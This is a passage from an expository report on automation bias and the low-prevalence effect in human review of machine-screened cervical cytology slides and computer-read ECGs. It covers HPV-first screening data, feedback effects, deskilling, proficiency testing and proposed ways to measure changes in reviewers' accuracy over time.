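| Slides that led directly to colposcopy referral | 3.6% | 33.4% |
| Slides called high-grade | 1.3% | 10.9% |
| CIN2+ found after direct referral, per 1,000 women | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Colposcopies after direct referral that found CIN2+ | 43% | 43% |

The change has also occurred outside England. *Building the foundations for an organized population-based cervical cancer screening program*, which describes a pilot in Catalonia, reports that ASC-US and LSIL each made up about 15 percent of HPV-positive cases.

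The English laboratories found more disease per woman with HPV-first screening, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. But readers also knew that every woman whose slide they saw had HPV, and the study can't separate the effect of this knowledge from that of the higher rate of abnormal slides. If readers had merely become more willing to call cells abnormal, they should have sent more healthy women for colposcopy. Instead, the share of colposcopies that found CIN2+ held steady, including for borderline results, where every referred woman had HPV under both approaches.

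Rebolj and colleagues also followed the laboratories quarter by quarter from 2013 to the end of 2016. They thought any excess of abnormal reports might shrink as staff got used to HPV-positive slides. Four of the six laboratories tended to report more abnormalities when staff knew the HPV status, and overall this continued throughout the period. The measure was a ratio between two kinds of reading by the same staff, so it would not have shown a decline that affected both equally.

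AutoPap slightly raised the share of abnormal slides among those people viewed, because it removed up to a quarter of all slides, the ones that looked least suspicious. The ThinPrep imager and Genius leave that share unchanged because a cytotechnologist still judges every slide.

Over-readers of ECGs look for the computer's mistakes, which become rarer as the software improves. If the low-prevalence effect applies here, over-readers will accept a larger share of those mistakes as they become rarer. Patients could still be better off. For example, if a program's error rate fell from 12 to 2 percent while the share of errors that over-readers accept rose from 30 to 50 percent, the share of signed reports containing a machine error would fall from 3.6 to 1 percent. The Brno experiment can't test whether over-readers accept a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, because it didn't vary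 how often the single suggestions were wrong.

### Skill that never forms, or fades

An over-reader needs enough skill to read the tracing without the computer. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review of research from 1966 to 2002, found that physicians of every specialty and training level often made errors when their readings were compared with those of experts. Cardiologists also disagreed substantially with one another. Misreadings seldom harmed patients, however. The review found no evidence-based minimum number of readings for gaining or keeping the skill, and most proposed standards rested on expert consensus.

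The meta-analysis described earlier found that people with more training read electrocardiograms better. But it compared different people at different career stages, so it can't show whether a cardiologist who has worked with computer readings for 20 years has lost skill, or whether today's trainees learn less than people who started with tracings that had no computer reading.

Residents who see the computer's reading first plausibly learn less. A resident who sees "atrial fibrillation" before looking for P waves gets less practice at finding them. But residents could also learn from the computer's readings, because most are correct and each one is a worked example. The single-session experiments measured how advice changed doctors' answers that day, but not what the doctors learned. A direct test would randomly assign new residents to see the computer's text either before or only after recording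 their own reading of each tracing. A year later, all of them would read the same new tracings unaided.

In cytology, Crothers and Darragh (2014) expected vaccination and new screening guidelines to give cytologists fewer chances to identify serious lesions. The English figures complicate that forecast. In 10,000 slides, a reader would see about 130 called high-grade under cytology-first screening and about 1,090 under HPV-first screening. A reader could therefore get more practice with abnormal cells even as the total number of abnormal slides falls, provided that fewer people share the work.

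That would probably require larger laboratories. Rebolj and colleagues cite a British code of practice that requires each laboratory to read at least 35,000 slides a year. If only 12 percent of women need a slide, a laboratory would have to serve roughly 290,000 women a year to reach that number, ignoring repeat tests. Readers in the remaining laboratories could stay in practice, but the country would have fewer readers.

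Searching a whole slide is a separate skill, and cytotechnologists use it less when machines choose the fields or gallery images. ProPath's glass-slide rescreening, described earlier, preserves some of that practice. The comparisons of imagers and manual screening did not follow readers for years, so they don't show whether searching gets worse without practice.

Johnson, Hawkins, Renshaw and their colleagues tracked three individual cytotechnologists using the ThinPrep imager as their average output rose from 87 to 118 slides a day. They knew of no earlier study that had followed how rising workload affected individual performance. The sample was very small, and any change in accuracy could come from the faster pace rather than a loss of skill.

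### When a better machine earns more trust

*Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* argues that more accurate systems may increase automation bias because people rely on them more. It also describes automation complacency, in which users who are confident in a system become less vigilant. For example, a doctor might stop checking the ST segment unless the software flags it. The commentary presents this as a risk and has no data of its own on how doctors' reliance changes.

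Some of this extra reliance would be reasonable. Suppose a rhythm question has two possible answers, the computer is right with probability *a*, the doctor is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the computer is right is

*a*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*].

When a doctor who is right 75 percent of the time disagrees with the computer, the chance that the computer is right is 50 percent if it is equally accurate, 71 percent if it is right 88 percent of the time, and 94 percent if it is right 98 percent of the time. A doctor who had learned how good the program was would be right to overrule it less often, and so would catch fewer of its mistakes. The doctor should still overrule it when the evidence on the tracing is clear, and has to look at the tracing to find that evidence.

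This makes trust hard to study from hospital records, because a falling edit rate could reflect either sensible deference or neglect. The decline at Cedars-Sinai could be due to growing trust or to the other causes given earlier. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues can't show whether the early run of correct ratings made radiologists more likely to follow later errors, because every participant saw that run. To test this, researchers would need a comparison group that saw errors from the start.

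### Feedback can make caution worse

Caruso and colleagues found that giving readers feedback after every case enlarged the low-prevalence effect, even though feedback seems an obvious way to maintain their performance. When nearly every case is normal, most of the feedback confirms that "normal" was correct, so readers learn to expect normal results.

In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested 21 laboratory professionals, mostly medical technologists. The participants looked for blasts, abnormal cells that can indicate leukaemia, in automatically captured images of white blood cells. After 120 images, the researchers cut the share of blasts from 50 to 20 percent without telling them. Participants became more reluctant to report a blast when they were getting feedback, but the same people showed no reliable shift without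 it.

The professionals shifted less than the novices, so experience may offer some protection. But even professionals who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year shifted. Feedback also didn't improve anyone's discrimination, although 360 images may be too few for an experienced technologist to learn much.

Clinicians who aren't told their results may still be affected, even though no shift appeared without feedback. Lyu and colleagues point out that people who already know a disease is rare can become cautious anyway, as the mammogram readers may have done. Some of the blood-cell readers were reluctant to report blasts when the experiment began, perhaps because of habits from work.

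Readers may try to balance false alarms against misses. A reader who hears mostly about false alarms would then report fewer abnormalities, and feedback about misses would lead a reader to report more. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them too willing to report cancer.

Cytology laboratories learn about false alarms from biopsies and HPV tests done after an abnormal report, and about misses from the federal five-year look-back at earlier slides. Vaccination could increase the share of feedback about false alarms, because a lower rate of disease means more false alarms for every true finding. A laboratory that shared only its false-alarm results could unintentionally make its readers too reluctant to report abnormalities.

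Inserting extra abnormal cases is another possible remedy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) tested this in simulated breast screening. Participants found more targets, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled to 20 percent, too many for a real programme. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) calls the effect difficult to mitigate. The few inserted errors proposed earlier for auditing ECG readers would only measure performance.

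### What proficiency tests and training can preserve

The annual Pap proficiency test gives screeners a reason to maintain their knowledge, but the low-prevalence effect strengthens the earlier objection that the test contains too many abnormal slides. If the Boston cytologists' error rates applied, a screener who missed about one abnormality in six on the test would miss nearly one in three in routine screening.

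A ten-slide test is also too short to reveal a gradual decline. Ignoring the extra penalties for serious mistakes, a screener who classifies 95 percent of slides correctly has a 91 percent chance of passing by getting at least nine right. If the screener's accuracy falls to 90 percent, the chance of passing is still 74 percent. National results could reveal a change too small to show in one person's score, as long as the slides stayed equally difficult and the figures were adjusted for people who failed and left the profession.

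Screeners in England's programme complete two years of mandatory training and an update every three years, according to Rebolj and colleagues, and the code of practice limits them to five hours of screening a day. The programme uses a second rapid review of all samples to check how many abnormalities each screener finds, and publishes the results so that laboratories can be compared. The researchers credit training and monitoring with preventing over-calling when screeners knew a sample's HPV status. That is plausible, but all six laboratories had these safeguards, so the study can't show how screeners would have performed without them.

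### Finding a real before-and-after comparison

Many laboratories already keep some of the records needed to look for a decline in reviewers' performance. In a College of American Pathologists survey reported by Goyal and Souers (2025), 399 of 451 laboratories recorded a discrepancy rate when assessing their cytologists. Goyal and Souers expect quality measures to need refining as screening guidelines and tools change. A discrepancy rate can stay flat while both readers get worse, so it needs an independent check.

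Evans and colleagues inserted cases of known diagnosis among the mammograms that radiologists read. Each radiologist saw only about eight inserted cases on average, and none reported recognising one as out of place. A laboratory with digital slides could do the same, repeating the exercise every few years with sets of equal difficulty to track reviewers' performance over time.

For ECGs, a before-and-after comparison may be possible with existing records. Cedars-Sinai has both the computer's text and the signed report for tracings going back to 2011. Blinded experts could reread samples from early and late in the years when 12SL version 22 was in use, and calculate the error-acceptance rate for each period. They would need about 290 machine errors from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent. If the program misread 12 percent of tracings, they would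 have to reread about 2,400 per period. Comparing the same physicians in both periods would help rule out staff turnover as the explanation for any change.
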